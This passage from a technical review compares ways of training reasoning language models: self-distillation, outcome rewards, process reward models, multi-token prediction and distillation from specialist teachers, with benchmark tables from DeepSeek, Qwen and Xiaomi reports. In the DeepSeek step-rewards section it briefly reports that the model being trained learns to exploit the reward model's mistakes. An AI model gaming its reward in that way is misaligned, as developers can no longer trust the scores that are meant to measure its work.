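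Richer supervision can even harm models that reason at length before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with full solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, and all five lost accuracy on three mathematics competitions. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 6.4, 5.7 and 5.7 points, so the larger models did only slightly better.

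The solution itself caused at least part of the harm. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had only the problem, but fell from 37.2% to 35.0% when the same teacher also had the solution. Giving a self-teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trace the harm to a loss of expressed uncertainty. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time. Without help, it solved 30%, and its answers averaged 13,054 tokens, including 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in the prompt, it solved 98%, and its answers averaged 1,873 tokens, including 9 such words. A student that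 imitates this confident style without seeing the solution commits to its first idea and has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without access to the solution. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on the answers written with the solution, but only to 51.0% after training on the others. Every training answer was correct, so the harm came from how the model had reached them. *Small Models Struggle* had found that weak student models copied words like "wait" without gaining accuracy. In a model that can already reconsider its reasoning, the same words may accompany useful reasoning steps.

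*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar test on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four did worse on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. The strongest fell from 50% to 30%. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 16.7% to 10%, a difference of only two problems.

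These results show where the predictive law stops working. If a solution raises accuracy from 30% to 98%, the gap is 68 points, and the line fitted to the Qwen3 models would predict an impossible gain of about 101 points. When Kim and colleagues trained this model with SDPO and full solutions, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% of its original value. He and colleagues had fitted the law to programming problems, with the models' long reasoning switched off. Being able to use a solution is evidently not enough for training to succeed if the student cannot reach the same certainty without it.

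Self-distillation can still help in other subjects. In Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry experiments, an Olmo model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better version of GRPO, and its answers were much shorter with SDPO. Kim and colleagues think that a confident style works when the test questions closely resemble the training questions, but fails when a model faces many kinds of unfamiliar problems. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions, using demonstrations that contained no written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% and its answers became only slightly shorter.

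The length allowed for an answer also matters. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Kaur and colleagues' students did as well as before training or better, because they had learned to finish sooner. They fell behind the original models at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, which gave the original models time to check and revise. However, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote its training attempts without long reasoning kept its original accuracy, even though it reasoned at length in the test. Tian and colleagues' students also practised without long reasoning, which may be why full solutions did not harm them.

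The direction-adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues treats tokens differently according to how certain the student is. In routine calculations, where the next token is nearly settled, the self-teacher's guidance made individual steps more accurate. Where several continuations were plausible, it made the student much less likely to express doubt and did not improve step accuracy. The method therefore pulls the student towards the self-teacher where the student is nearly certain and pushes it away where the student is uncertain, while the outcome reward still favours correct answers. It beat GRPO by 3.9, 3.7 and 6.0 points at the three model sizes. The same solutions that were useless under plain SDPO thus helped all three models, although the models' size and initial skill had not changed.

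## What developers report from training large models

Most of the controlled experiments on rationales, step rewards and written feedback used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Developers train models with hundreds of billions, and the technical reports some of them publish are often the only public evidence at that scale. But developers choose which tests to publish, and they usually run them to build a better model, not to isolate one cause.

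Capacity here mostly means the number of parameters. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so they have a total size and a smaller active size.

### Step rewards at DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried process reward models while training its reasoning model and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since models may label steps poorly and people cannot label enough of them. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the training process.

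The team still found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, their benefits did not justify the computation they needed. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which judges helped select answers, but policies trained on their scores sometimes collapsed. The team's account includes no scores, so it is unclear whether step rewards were useless or helped too little to justify the computation.

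DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters by rewarding only correct final answers and use of the required format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model made 16 attempts at each training problem, so it would often have had at least one correct answer to learn from.

The same approach failed with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and the team concluded that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the model. But the team also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Prior skill in mathematics may therefore have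 mattered as much as size.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek preferred distillation for smaller models. It fine-tuned six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on outcome rewards for more than 10,000 steps to check whether reinforcement learning could do as well.

| Test | Outcome rewards | Distillation | Difference (points) |
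|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | +25.6 |
| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% | +2.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | +7.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | +17.0 |

Distillation did much better, partly because a written solution contains more information than a score. The student also benefited from far more computation than the model trained on scores, because the teacher was about 20 times the student's size and had been through its own reinforcement learning.

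DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times the score of GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not reason at length. The amount of training data may explain why this student did well when other small students did badly on long solutions. Luo and colleagues' student of the same size recovered once it had 32,000 solutions, and DeepSeek used 25 times as many examples.

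DeepSeek also tested long solutions on a much larger student, the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two versions of this model, one trained on short rationales and the other on data that expert models had produced with the help of DeepSeek-R1. The second version scored 83.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.6% for the first, and its answers were about twice as long. Large students in the controlled experiments also did better with long solutions.

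The developer Qwen made a similar choice for the six smallest models in its Qwen3 family, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each student first learned to reproduce answers written by larger models. In the second phase, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers while a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters supplied probabilities for every next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this phase lets the student practise continuing its own text, mistakes included, which it must do later but would not practise if it saw only a teacher's text.

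The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had completed the first phase.

| | Before | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
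| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Qwen's distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation, but the figure of 1,800 GPU hours cannot include training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation into a single student works less well than ordinary training when the computation used to train the teacher is counted. Qwen's result doesn't contradict this, because the Qwen team needed the large models anyway and could divide the computation used to train them among six students.

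The team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 after distillation and 90.0% after reinforcement learning. For AIME 2025, the figures were 86.7% and 83.3%. Each competition has 30 problems, so each difference is one problem.

The comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning covers only one model size. The finished models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored 10.7% and 48.3% on AIME 2024, but without versions trained by reinforcement learning, nobody can tell which gained more from its teacher.

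### Multi-token prediction at two scales

DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction on models of two sizes. The smaller had 15.7 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, and the larger had 228.7 billion, 20.9 billion of them active. The team trained each model with and without a module that predicts one additional token, then removed the module before testing. The table shows the change in score, in points.

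| Test | 15.7 billion | 228.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | +6.1 | +9.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Average of all nine tests | +2.6 | +1.8 |

Both models gained, which roughly fits the sweep on code by Gloeckle and colleagues, where the extra targets began to help somewhere between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. In that sweep the gain then grew with model size, but here the smaller model gained more on average. It still does if we exclude HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, with an average gain of 2.1 points against 0.9 for the larger model. But the smaller model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the larger on 540 billion, so the difference could come from the amount of training.

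The extra token improved particular skills but hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. The smaller model's loss stayed at 0.729 bits per byte, and the larger one's fell from 0.658 to 0.657.

The models with the extra module also received more computation, because DeepSeek added the module to an unchanged model, whereas Gloeckle and colleagues had removed a layer to compensate. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the test leaves out the added training time. Training the plain model for longer might have produced part of the benefit. DeepSeek evidently considered the method worthwhile, since its next generation of models also used it.

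### One student, many specialists

Large models can also get worse at some skills when they train on many tasks. The Qwen team tested its 32-billion-parameter model during the last stages of training, which added general tasks to mathematics and programming. The model's score for using tools rose from 63.3% to 85.5%, but its score fell from 83.8% to 81.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and from 68.4% to 65.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The team suspected that the broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, but it accepted the loss. The declines are small, but they are negative transfer as the term is used in the multi-task experiments.

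Several developers now respond by training a separate specialist for each subject and then distilling them all into one student. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi uses this method. Each specialist starts as a copy of the student and improves through reinforcement learning in its own subject. The student then attempts problems from every subject, and the specialist in that subject re-rates each attempt. Each token gets the same kind of weight as in self-distillation, but the specialist replaces the model that has read the feedback.

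Ma and colleagues tested alternatives on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method recovered, averaged over the three subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialists | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 1 |
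| Reinforcement learning, subjects mixed | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, one subject at a time | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| Copying the specialists' solutions | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

On-policy distillation scored best overall, but it beat mixed reinforcement learning by only 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 points. The largest gain is eight software tasks out of 500, measured in a single run of the test.

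The student also learned faster, levelling off after about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts in two of the subjects, while mixed reinforcement learning needed at least 150,000 in each. However, each specialist had already used 150,000 to 175,000 attempts, so the total was no lower. The advantage is that the developer can train specialists in parallel and restart one without disturbing the others.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above the specialist teacher's 93.9%. On software tasks, its score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, slightly below the specialist teacher's 74.2%. A dense signal can thus help a very large model, but Ma and colleagues compare the model only with an earlier version of itself and its teachers, not with a version trained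 with mixed reinforcement learning.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. The two models trained this way have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialist teachers, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a lightweight model with four. For *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers were earlier versions of the model itself, which helped it recover skills it had lost in later stages. One attempt per problem was enough in that stage, because the weights used in the training updates come from the teacher rather than from comparing attempts.

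Small models still learn mostly from larger ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) repeats the Qwen3 recipe for small models that also read images. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more specific reason for distillation. Reinforcement learning worked for a 4-billion-parameter document-reading model, but a 0.8-billion-parameter version drifted further from its starting point and got worse at reading tables, so the developers used the larger model as its teacher. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that distillation from a larger model consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

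Developers also still use outcome rewards alongside a teacher. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 adds these rewards to the teachers' weights so the student can surpass its teachers.

In these reports, the dense signal comes from a teacher's probabilities, not from step scores. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself judges attempts at tasks without a checkable answer against written criteria, and is trained to judge as well as to answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained only on rewards that a program can check, because noise in a trained reward model could mask the signal. Other developers may use step scores or written feedback without reporting it.

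### Teachers that do not suit the student

Distillation does not always show the advantage it had with Qwen3. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), students that learned from a 12-billion-parameter translation model came close to the corresponding released models but did not consistently match them.

Mistakes by the teacher might be one cause of such disappointments. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the AllSpark team first checks a few of the teacher's answers to each problem. If the teacher proves reliable, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Otherwise, it learns from outcome rewards. This method beat plain distillation in mathematics, programming and instruction following, for students with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters.

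*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a controlled study, seems to suggest the opposite. It compared teachers trained with the same recipe as the student to teachers that had received further training. The further-trained teachers helped the student even on problems they could not solve. The same-recipe teachers did not help, even on problems they had the ability to solve. The two results are compatible if the AllSpark students gained from the outcome rewards on difficult problems rather than from avoiding the teacher's mistakes.

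A strong teacher can also make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was much better at mathematics. The student's average on the two mathematics tests fell from 50.0% to 48.6%. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the average fell below 1%. At the start of training, this teacher's predictions differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did.

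*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that a teacher too close to the student adds little, while one too far away favors text the student would almost never produce. The number of parameters does not determine that distance. The Qwen team successfully distilled a teacher of 32 or 235 billion parameters into a 30-billion-parameter student. This student was built on the same pretrained network as Ma and colleagues' student, but the Qwen team had first fine-tuned it on answers from larger models, which probably brought its predictions closer to the teacher's before on-policy distillation began.
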